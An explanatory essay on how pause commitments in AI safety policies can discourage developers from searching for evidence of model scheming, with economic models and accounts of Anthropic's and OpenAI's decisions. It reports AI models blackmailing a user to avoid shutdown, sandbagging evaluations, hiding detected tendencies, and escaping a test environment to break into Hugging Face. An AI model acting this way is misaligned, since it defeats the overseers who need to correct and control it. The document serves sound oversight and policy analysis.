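# Incentives for AI developers not to look for evidence that would trigger a pause

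## How a pause comes to depend on what the developer finds

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and tendencies before release, and often during training. Several have published policies that require them to add safeguards, or to stop work until the safeguards are ready, if a test result is bad enough. A finding can therefore delay a very expensive project, and the people best placed to make it mostly work for the company that would have to stop. This gives the company a reason to look less hard. The incentive applies to any dangerous finding, but it causes the most trouble when testers are checking whether a model deceives the people overseeing it.

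### Testing a model for deception

Researchers call this kind of deception scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. A scheming model behaves well while someone is watching and acts on its own aims when discovery looks unlikely. A chatbot that gets its facts wrong or openly refuses an instruction is not scheming. One danger the paper lists is that a model with very strong hacking abilities underperforms on purpose in testing, and its evaluators classify it as a medium risk.

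An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. In a well-known 2025 example, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave various models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, every model tried to get around the user's plans, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. The researchers had worked to produce this result. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, explained that when a model alerted the CEO instead, the team added a line to the prompt saying the CEO was on a plane, and they kept removing alternatives until the harmful act looked like the best option left.

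That work is elicitation, the effort to bring out an ability or tendency that a model has but does not readily show. How much a tester finds depends a good deal on how hard they try. A tester who had stopped at the email to the CEO would have had nothing alarming to report. Testers can miss abilities in the same way, since a model that seems unable to do something may manage it with a different prompt, some extra training or better tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

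A finding becomes a trigger when a rule ties a burdensome response to it. The most burdensome is usually a pause, meaning a halt or marked slowdown in training, internal use or release.

### The if-then commitment

Most of these rules come from one idea. METR's policy director, Painter (2025), recalls in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that builds tests of dangerous capabilities, worked it out in early 2023 with advisers including Paul Christiano. Holden Karnofsky, who collaborated with METR on the idea, set out its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them.

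In Karnofsky's worked example, a model could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then release it only in a form that would reliably keep a determined user from getting that help. It could store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not even keep the model. Since nobody can say exactly when a model crosses such a threshold, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests indicate that a model is getting close.

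Part of the appeal was political. People who expected dangerous AI within a few years and people who never expected it could support the same commitment, because the skeptics thought it would require little of developers beyond running the tests. But this makes the whole agreement depend on the tests.

The idea spread quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) carries a changelog that dates its first version to September 19, 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this type, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contains a tally of what is in them:

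| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The last two rows cover different sets of companies. According to METR, Magic and NVIDIA set conditions for halting development but do not commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities. They have promised to stop if they find certain evidence, but not to search thoroughly for it.

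These policies keep changing. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its own framework that August.

### Who searches and who pays

Developers do most of the testing themselves. At OpenAI, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The scores inform that decision but don't settle it, because the group also applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. Senior leadership can then accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also judges its own progress, as well as setting its own goals and deciding what to redact from its reports.

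Outsiders also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own evaluations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR unusually deep access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But this was a pilot, and METR depended on the companies for both the models and non-public information about how the companies used them.

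A conflict of interest arises when the party searching for evidence controls the search and stands to lose from a finding. Control includes deciding which tests to run, how much elicitation to do, when to stop and what score counts as a positive. If either condition is missing, the conflict mostly disappears. A government inspector may have full control of the search but loses no revenue when a model fails. A developer required to run a fixed test in a fixed way, with the result going straight to a regulator, would still want to avoid a bad result but could do little to prevent one.

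A pause gives developers a reason to test less only if it also depends on what the tests find. A pause that came on a set date, whatever the tests showed, might be just as expensive, but it would not discourage testing.

A pause could threaten the survival of some developers. Painter mentions a company of about 30 people that might have to halt its research and move the entire team onto information security to meet the requirements that would apply once it crossed its own thresholds. Looking for evidence that would trigger a pause also costs money, though far less than a pause would. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing bill.

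There is some direct testimony that this incentive affects judgment. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version rewarded the company for not declaring that a model had reached a threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, describes "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessment. Companies seldom volunteer such things about themselves, so the admission is good evidence, though it also helped to justify dropping an inconvenient promise.

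A developer with a dangerous model can fail to pause in three ways. It may not look for evidence of the danger. It may look and find some, but not declare that the trigger has been met. Or it may declare that the trigger has been met and continue anyway.

In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model, an example of a developer not looking for evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI was avoiding a discovery. But an outsider who sees only a gap in the logs cannot tell an honest misjudgment from a convenient one.

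Failure to declare is even harder to observe, because the company holds the evidence. Reporting laws are of limited help. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials concluded the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies, and developers that chose to disclose.

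A developer that declares a finding can still avoid pausing by invoking an escape clause or rewriting the rule. One reader commented under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company that can change its commitment whenever it likes has not committed to pausing at all. That is a serious complaint about enforcement, but enforcement is a separate problem from the incentive not to find evidence. Once a developer has declared a finding, employees, regulators and the public can argue about what it should do next. The incentive not to find evidence affects the earlier steps of searching and declaring, where outsiders may never learn that there was anything to argue about.

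### Triggers for capability and triggers for deception

Nearly all the triggers companies have published concern a model's capabilities. The most common in METR's comparison are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some policies address models that pretend to agree with their developers. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, and Naver and xAI list loss of control among the risks they cover.

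OpenAI's 2025 framework treats dangerous capabilities more strictly than deception. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Deception is listed under "research categories", which have milder responses. If a model deliberately underperforms on tests, OpenAI would improve its elicitation or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. If a model deceives its overseers or sabotages safeguards, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards still work, but only if the model is already dangerous in one of the tracked areas. Neither finding would halt development by itself. The previous version had only one sentence on misalignment, which called for dependable evidence that a model was sufficiently aligned. It didn't explain how to determine this,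 as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains.

Anthropic's policy had a similar gap. In 2025 the company listed deception among the capabilities for which it might later set thresholds (*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, 2025). Its 2026 policy includes a threshold for high-stakes sabotage. If a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic must describe the model's capabilities and the company's monitoring.

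Stronger triggers for deception exist mainly as proposals. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from a British nonprofit that tests for scheming, lists four claims a developer should be able to make before it continues frontier development:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong evaluations found no tendency to do so;
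- the model never tried it during internal use;
- the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

If these were treated as a rule, failure to support any one of them would trigger a pause. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and its guidelines also cover investigating misalignment incidents. OpenAI would like these documents to grow into safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It was still writing the framework at the time.

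Much of the evidence about deception triggers is therefore indirect. The triggers that have actually fired concern capability, as when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The incentive should carry over, because it comes from who pays and who controls the search. The difficulty of the search does not carry over so neatly. Balesni and colleagues split the probability that a scheming model causes an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

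P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will)

Capability tests provide evidence about whether a model can scheme and how much harm it could do. A deception trigger depends on whether the model would scheme, and Balesni and colleagues consider the science on that question too immature to be the main basis for a safety argument.

Evidence of scheming is harder to interpret than evidence of a dangerous capability. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but one that writes a blackmail email may be scheming or may be following the cues of a contrived story. In July 2025 the UK institute criticized many scheming evaluations for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, and compared them to the 1970s studies that credited chimpanzees with sign language. Researchers in the field replied that the criticism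 applies to only some papers, as the institute had already acknowledged. A developer facing a pause could easily adopt the skeptical reading, since reputable researchers share it.

Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, but in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* it was still unsure whether that advice had been overcautious. A clean result is even less conclusive. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that a hard search for bad behavior might show that a model is scheming but cannot give very strong evidence that it isn't. Capability findings can be ambiguous too, but a tester can at least point to the task the model completed.

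Training can also remove the signs of a behavior without removing the behavior itself. Testers can avoid this problem when they measure capabilities. OpenAI runs its capability evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so teaching the released model to refuse does not hide what it can do. No equivalent version exists for a tendency to deceive. If a developer trains against whatever an evaluation caught, the model may lose the tendency or may learn to hide the signs that were detected, and the same evaluation will find nothing in either case.

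Apollo Research's comparison of the two versions of Opus 4 shows how much a result can depend on the choice of test. The released model schemed about half as often as the early one when the prompt gave it no goal and no nudge, but there was no significant change when the prompt pushed it strongly toward a goal. A developer that ran only the first test would have reported a large improvement. Apollo has since argued that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, and that third parties should also examine intermediate versions, the training environments and reward signals, and what the developer did when warning signs appeared.

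## Working out whether a rule makes looking unprofitable

Six quantities are enough for a rough estimate of whether a pause rule discourages searching. Take a developer that has trained a model and is deciding whether to search it for scheming. Let

- p be the chance that the model schemes;
- d be the detection rate, the chance that the search finds scheming if it is there;
- c be the cost of the search;
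- K be the cost of the pause that a finding triggers;
- L be the harm the developer itself would suffer from undetected scheming, such as lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its own systems;
- H be the harm to everyone, the developer included.

A developer that doesn't search expects to lose p·L. A developer that searches spends c straight away. With probability p·d it then finds scheming and pays K instead of L, and with probability p·(1 − d) the search misses and the developer suffers L anyway. Its expected loss is c + p·d·K + p·(1 − d)·L. Subtracting this from p·L gives what the developer gains by searching, and putting H in place of L gives what society gains:

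developer's gain = p·d·(L − K) − c

society's gain = p·d·(H − K) − c

Suppose the model has a 5% chance of scheming and the search has a 60% chance of catching it. The search costs $10 million and a pause costs $2 billion. Undetected scheming would cost the developer $0.5 billion and everyone together $20 billion. These numbers are illustrative. The search has a 3% chance of finding something (5% × 60%), so the two gains are:

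developer: 3% × ($0.5bn − $2bn) − $10m = −$55m

society: 3% × ($20bn − $2bn) − $10m = +$530m

A developer that cared only about money would not search, although searching would leave society $530 million better off.

This conflict exists across a wide range of pause costs. Searching is bad for the developer and good for society whenever K lies between L − c/(p·d) and H − c/(p·d), which here means from about $167 million to $19.7 billion. If a pause cost more than that, searching would be bad for society too, and the problem would be the rule itself.

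Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Developer's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$55m | +$530m |
| The search is free | −$45m | +$540m |
| Detection rate of 90% | −$78m | +$800m |
| 20% chance of scheming | −$190m | +$2,150m |
| A pause costs $0.1bn | +$2m | +$587m |
| The developer would suffer $3bn | +$20m | +$530m |

Making the search free barely helps, because most of the developer's loss comes from the pause. Better tests make searching less attractive because they are more likely to find something, so a developer that has to run some test would rather run a weak one. Probably the worst feature of this kind of rule is that the more a developer suspects its model (the higher p is), the more it expects to lose by checking. All of this reverses once L is well above K.

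The formula assumes that a pause prevents the harm completely and costs society as much as it costs the developer. The second assumption probably overstates society's cost, because customers of a paused developer can often buy from a competitor. The formula also ignores false alarms. If the search wrongly flags 5% of honest models, the gain from searching falls by 95% × 5% × $2bn, or $95 million, for both the developer and society. The developer would then lose $150 million by searching, while society would still gain $435 million. Developers have good reason to worry about false alarms, because evidence of scheming is hard to interpret, but in this example the expected loss from false alarms is far too small to make searching a mistake for society.

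Developers also choose how much to search. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat detection as something that builds up. They rank dangers by severity and give the tests a sensitivity r at each level of severity. If a model has really reached level y, the chance that the tests show it has passed a threshold y* is

d = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

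More testing always raises the detection rate, d, but each addition helps less than the one before. Suppose each $10 million round of testing catches 60% of whatever the earlier rounds missed. Society should pay for five rounds, which bring the detection rate to 99%. A developer with $3 billion of its own at stake would pay for two and stop at 84%. So a developer that wants to search will still stop too early, because it ignores the harm to everyone else. Bova and colleagues built their model for dangerous capabilities, but a scheming AI that recognizes tests might evade every round in the same way, and then the later rounds would add less.

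### What compulsory disclosure does to testing

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem in rules that make firms publish what they know about their products. According to *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), a seller will decline to test only if disclosure is compulsory. If sellers may withhold results, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result, so the seller does better to test and publish. But if sellers must publish whatever they know, a silent seller can honestly say that it doesn't know, and buyers have no reason to assume the worst.

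Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing is free. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let the cost differ between firms. In their model, each firm makes a different product and must pay for a test to learn how much harm its product does. Consumers know the range of possible harms but can't see which firms have tested. They lower what they will pay by the harm they expect.

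A small example similar to their model shows the effect. A product costs nothing to make, and each unit does either $2 or $6 of harm, with equal probability. A harmless version would sell 10 units at a price of zero and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. At the most profitable price, the firm earns $16 if buyers know the harm is $2, $4 if they know it is $6, and $9 if they expect the average of $4.

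If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests earns $16 or $4, which averages $10. A firm that doesn't test earns $9, so the test is worth $1.

If firms can instead keep bad results to themselves, and 40% of them test, buyers can't tell whether a silent firm skipped the test or got bad news. They rationally expect $4.50 of harm, so a silent firm earns about $7.56. A firm that tests earns $16 if the news is good and can still earn $7.56 if it is bad, for an average of $11.78. The test is now worth about $4.22, more than four times as much as before, because bad news costs the firm less and not testing costs it more.

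Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Firms run more tests when disclosure is voluntary but hide the bad results, whereas consumers learn everything the firms know when it is compulsory. The case for voluntary disclosure depends on the extra good news that reaches consumers. Bad news matters most for a model that might be scheming, so this argument is weaker for AI developers than for makers of ordinary products.

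A pause rule can also weaken the incentive to look more than a disclosure rule can. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory disclosure lowers the value of a test but never makes it negative before subtracting the cost of testing. The firm can respond to bad news however it likes, and it always has the option of adjusting its price and selling the same quantity, which leaves it no worse off on average than if it had never tested. A pause takes that freedom away, so p·d·(L − K) can be negative even when the search costs nothing.

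Stricter enforcement involves a similar tradeoff. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) analyzes a firm that may pay a fine if the authorities catch it hiding results. Stricter enforcement makes the firm less selective about what it reports, but also leads it to search less. In the base example, if the developer could hide a finding and fix the model quietly, K would drop out and searching would earn it 3% × $0.5bn − $10m, or $5 million. If a finding leads to a pause with probability q, the gain is $5m − q × $60m, so a chance of a pause above about 8% is enough to deter the developer from searching. Leaving the rule unenforced would restore the search, but society would depend on private fixes that nobody outside can check, and a fix that only taught the model to hide better would prevent little harm.

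The basic formula omits the value of a clean result. In the example, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of scheming from 5% to about 2%, and customers might pay for that reassurance. If a clean result is worth $100 million to the developer, the search goes from losing $55 million to earning $42 million. But a $1 million search that would catch scheming only 5% of the time earns the developer $95 million, because it almost always comes back clean. Rewarding clean results encourages thorough searching only if customers or regulators can tell a thorough search from a weak one.

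Buyers may not be suspicious enough of silence either. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, in which people with private information passed on good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld varied with their stated beliefs about the recipients. If buyers don't treat silence as a bad sign, a developer loses little by staying silent, and the pressure to test that Matthews and Postlewaite describe mostly disappears.

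### Liability for what a search turns up

Liability law works mainly by changing L in the formula. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared two common rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell found that this leads firms to gather the right amount of information about their risks, because if the developer has to pay for everyone's harm, L rises to H and the two gains become the same. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if its conduct fell below a required standard. The result then depends on the details of that standard, including whether a court considers the firm's decision to stay uninformed as well as its precautions.

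Shavell's result is encouraging, but it assumes that firms are indifferent to risk and have no insurance. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) drops both assumptions. In its model, a firm can learn about a risk for free, and doing so helps it choose the right precautions. But the firm might find out that it is dangerous and expensive to insure. If it stays uninformed, it can buy insurance that covers this possibility as well as the accident itself. A firm that dislikes risk enough does better to stay uninformed and insured.

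A developer also can't pay more than it has. If undetected scheming did $20 billion of harm and the developer had $5 billion, L would be $5 billion even if the court ordered more. That would still make searching profitable in the base example, but not for a small developer or a much larger disaster.

Monitoring can create liability. Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) explain that monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law but makes the firm more likely to be punished for the violations that still occur. Suppose employees would commit ten violations a year, and the authorities catch one in ten and fine the firm $10 million each time. The firm expects to pay $10 million a year. If monitoring prevents three violations but raises the authorities' chance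 of catching each of the other seven to 30%, the firm's expected fines rise to $21 million.

An AI developer faces a similar problem. Searches leave transcripts, scores and internal messages. If the developer carries on after an ambiguous result and the model later does harm, a plaintiff can use these records to show that the developer had been warned. So a search that fails to stop the harm may raise L, and a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise against running it. The analogy isn't exact, because Arlen's firm benefits when monitoring deters its employees from misconduct, while a developer benefits mainly from the chance to fix or withdraw the model.

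Arlen and Kraakman conclude that strict liability is generally better at getting firms to prevent misconduct, but that firms monitor, investigate and report better when the law requires them to. For an AI developer, strict liability would encourage work that lowers p, but might have little effect on d.

The analysis so far treats the developer as a single decision-maker, but a company's managers decide how much to search, and they don't bear the costs in proportion. A pause hurts this year's results, while undetected scheming may cause harm after the managers who skipped the search have left. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a study that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors had to pay out of their own pockets. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that managers' pay contracts often undermine law enforcement against both companies and the managers themselves.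 A manager may therefore assign L a much smaller value than the shareholders would.

Admati and colleagues also warn that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves can increase the total harm, because it makes misconduct more profitable. Lowering K, the cost of a pause, has a similar effect. It makes searching more attractive but weakens the developer's incentive to build an honest model in the first place. In the base example, a developer that searches saves $14 million by lowering the chance of scheming from 5% to 4%. If a pause cost only $0.1 billion, the same reduction would save it $2.6 million.

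### Avoiding knowledge without planning to

People can behave as this arithmetic predicts without doing the arithmetic. The best-known evidence is *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang. Participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. In the basic version, they could take $6 and leave the partner $1, or choose $5 for each. Of 19 people, 14 (74%) chose the equal split.

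In a second version, participants still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they couldn't see what the partner would get. Half the time the partner's payments were the same as before. The other half they were swapped, so that taking the $6 was better for both people. Participants could click a button to see the partner's payments for free, but 14 of the 32 (44%) didn't. Among the 16 for whom taking the $6 left the partner worse off, only 6 chose the equal split. Apparently, many people who would have been fair if they had known the partner's payments were happy not to find out.

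These are small groups, but the finding has held up. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined 56 comparisons from experiments of this type, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them. This gap is a better measure of the problem than the 40%, because some of the people who avoided the information may have been inattentive, or would have taken the money anyway. The gap shows that being able to avoid the facts changed what people did.

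In the formula, c was one click and K was the $1 that a fair person would give up after learning the truth. L was mostly the participants' guilt, and people feel less guilty when they don't know they have hurt someone. Staying ignorant therefore reduced L as well as avoiding K.

The same thing could happen inside an AI company. An engineer with a release date coming up might decide that another week of elicitation probably wouldn't show anything. A manager might leave a worrying transcript for the next review. Neither of them has to be avoiding evidence on purpose. Someone judging the developer afterwards could therefore correctly find no bad intent, even though the search stopped where it was convenient.

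The experiments don't show how often this happens in companies. The participants acted alone, for a few dollars, and nobody was going to investigate them. A company has many employees, and one persistent person may be enough to get a test run. But companies also split decisions between teams, so everyone could assume that somebody else has looked.

### Reasons a developer might search anyway

There are good arguments that the base example is too pessimistic. Each changes a particular part of the calculation, and it is possible to work out how large the change must be before the developer breaks even:

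| Argument | What it changes | Searching breaks even when |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models are bad products | Raises L | L reaches $2.33bn |
| Problems are cheaper to fix early | Lowers K | K falls to $167m |
| Outsiders would find the scheming anyway | Makes K harder to avoid | The chance of this reaches 92% |
| Courts can punish ignorance | Adds a penalty if harm follows and the developer didn't search | The penalty reaches $1.1bn |
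| Customers value a clean result | Adds a benefit when the search finds nothing | The benefit reaches $57m |
| Staff want to know | Adds a benefit whatever the result | The benefit reaches $55m |

The most natural argument for looking is product quality. A company selling an AI agent to banks doesn't want the agent to work against its customers, and a large developer could easily lose more than $2.33 billion in a public disaster. The developer also uses its own models to write code and do research, so it may be the first victim. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that some safety research makes products more useful. Training on human ratings of a model's answers began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful.

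A scheming model may be an excellent product for years, unlike a model that invents legal cases, which annoys customers straight away. The developer therefore has less commercial reason to look for scheming than for ordinary faults, unless it expects the model to be caught eventually or to do something disastrous. A pause also costs a large company more than a small one, so a bigger L doesn't by itself make looking profitable.

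A problem can cost a developer less if it is found early. If the developer can fix it by retraining a small part of the model in a week, K may be low enough for searching to be profitable. This is a reason to search during training, when a pause holds up less of the business. Searching early helps much less if the rule requires the same long pause no matter when the developer finds the problem.

If outsiders discover the scheming, the developer pays K as well as L, so a higher chance of outside discovery makes searching less unprofitable. If that chance is 50%, the developer's loss from searching falls from $55 million to $25 million. For searching to be profitable, outsiders would have to be almost certain to discover scheming that the developer's own search would catch only 60% of the time.

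Penalizing developers for not looking addresses the problem more directly. With a 5% chance of scheming, a $1.1 billion penalty for harm that follows a failure to search adds $55 million to the expected cost of not looking. A legal duty to know can have this effect. But a developer could avoid the penalty with a cheap search that finds nothing, so a court would have to judge how good the search was, not just whether it took place.

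The developer's staff may be the strongest reason to expect more searching than the base example predicts. Many AI researchers chose this work because they worry about dangerous models, and Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all founded partly to reduce large-scale risks. Researchers who think their employer is avoiding the truth may leave, and replacing them is expensive. Curiosity also motivates researchers to look, since a deceptive model is interesting. Together, these motives and the risk of losing staff could plausibly be worth $55 million to a large developer. But Delaney and colleagues left staff values out of their analysis because it was unclear how they would affect particular research choices, and because companies may care more about profit as the stakes grow.

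Their count covers 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, the area closest to building a better chatbot. Nine were about safety evaluations, three about honesty and one about deliberately building models that deceive or misbehave in order to study them. This suggests that commercial incentives draw safety research towards work that improves products, but the evidence is weak because companies don't publish everything and the count stops in mid-2024.

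Developers have since published some very unflattering results, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which counts against the idea that companies never want to find deception. But a finding of deception has rarely required a developer to stop anything, so K was close to zero when Anthropic ran that experiment. In the base example, a developer facing no pause gains $5 million by searching, so the formula predicts that it will search. Its willingness to search under those conditions gives little assurance that it would search as hard if the same finding cost it $2 billion.

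## What Anthropic and OpenAI did when their own thresholds came near

If a pause would hurt a developer far more than undetected danger would, the developer has a reason not to find anything that would trigger one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published enough about their decisions to let us compare what they did with what this incentive would predict. Anthropic removed its pause commitment without ever declaring that a model required a pause. OpenAI declared that a model had reached the company's highest danger level, and it stopped some of its work.

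### Anthropic's safety levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), that each one required. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop scaling up or delay the release. Williams and Freund describe this commitment to pause as implied and note that people still disagree about how strong it was. Some Anthropic employees treated it as very strong. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy.

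The policy also had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. But to use the clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. It could have avoided a pause without doing either by deciding that its model hadn't reached the threshold.

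Anthropic activated ASL-3, the first of the more demanding levels, in May 2025. The safeguards are meant to make its models harder to steal and to stop people from using them to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. According to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not established that the model was dangerous. The decision counts in Anthropic's favor, since a company determined to avoid its own threshold could have waited for clearer evidence.

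But Anthropic could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place without pausing. They took many teams a great deal of work, and the classifiers annoyed customers when they blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky believes the policy got Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse than they would otherwise have been.

The security requirement was also open to interpretation. Some staff thought that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorized access shouldn't be able to steal a model. Others thought the requirement didn't cover that kind of insider. Karnofsky considers the stricter version unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, and thinks the company probably met the easier one even without some of the controls it built for the purpose. A developer that writes its own requirements can reduce the work a trigger creates by choosing the easier interpretation after the fact.

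### Pressure to declare that a model falls short

People at Anthropic generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against hackers backed by a government. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the capabilities that trigger those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

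K in the formula had gone from the cost of a large engineering project to a threat to the company's position. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model had crossed one of these lines could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that he could see little public benefit in doing so. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made "unreasonable calls".

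Karnofsky was in a good position to know, because the policy was his main job from January 2025. But admitting that the pressure had affected the results would have discredited Anthropic's earlier assessments. One commenter under the post pointed out that Karnofsky has a large financial interest in the company through his wife. Karnofsky's colleague Drake Thomas offers some support. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that the old approach distorted incentives and judgment. Thomas also criticized Anthropic and himself for making the commitments sound firmer than they were, so he wasn't simply defending his employer.

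The statement about unreasonable calls does not rule out bias. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company can decide every close case in its own favor, even if each decision is reasonable on its own. An outsider would have to look at the whole series of decisions to notice this bias, and Anthropic's staff saw evidence that outsiders didn't.

A commitment with an escape clause can still create a lot of pressure. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. But a company that declares it has reached a threshold and then carries on breaks its word in public, and Mowshowitz argues that people's anger at a broken promise was the enforcement mechanism. A finding would therefore have harmed Anthropic whether it paused or not, so a rule can discourage a company from looking for evidence even if nobody expects the company to obey it.

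The timing made this worse, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and Anthropic didn't publish the new policy until a year later. During that year, the company still judged its models under the old rule, though Karnofsky, who was leading the revision, thought the rule's main consequence was a mistake. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to either pause, which he opposed, or hurriedly back out of the rule.

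### The grey zone

Karnofsky's main argument against the old commitment concerns the "grey zone", where a company can no longer make a good case that a model's risk is low but can't yet make a convincing case that it is high. The original plan assumed that evaluations would show clearly which was true, so that a company that paused could point to the results and governments would take notice.

ASL-3 was the first real test of that assumption, and it went badly. More than nine months after activating the safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a well-funded randomized controlled trial. Karnofsky expects future models to spend a long time in the same position. He thinks a company that paused alone while the evidence was unclear would look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit.

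Anyone writing a pause rule has to choose between requiring a pause unless the developer shows that the risk is low and requiring one only once the developer has shown that the risk is high. The first rule would take effect early, often before outsiders could see anything wrong. The second would take effect late, if at all, and a developer could avoid it by not collecting the evidence. The first rule rewards ignorance less, provided that an untested model counts as one whose risk the developer has not shown to be low.

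The gap is probably wider for scheming than for biological weapons, because a test that finds no scheming is only weak evidence that a model is honest. Almost no highly capable model could proceed under a rule that required strong evidence of honesty, but a rule that required proof of scheming might never stop one.

A commenter whom Mowshowitz identifies as aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Aysja argued that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to reach a consensus, no company can know that it is acting safely, and that uncertainty is a poor reason to remove the red lines. Aysja and Karnofsky agree that the measurements are inadequate, but disagree about whether a developer should wait for better ones even when its competitors won't.

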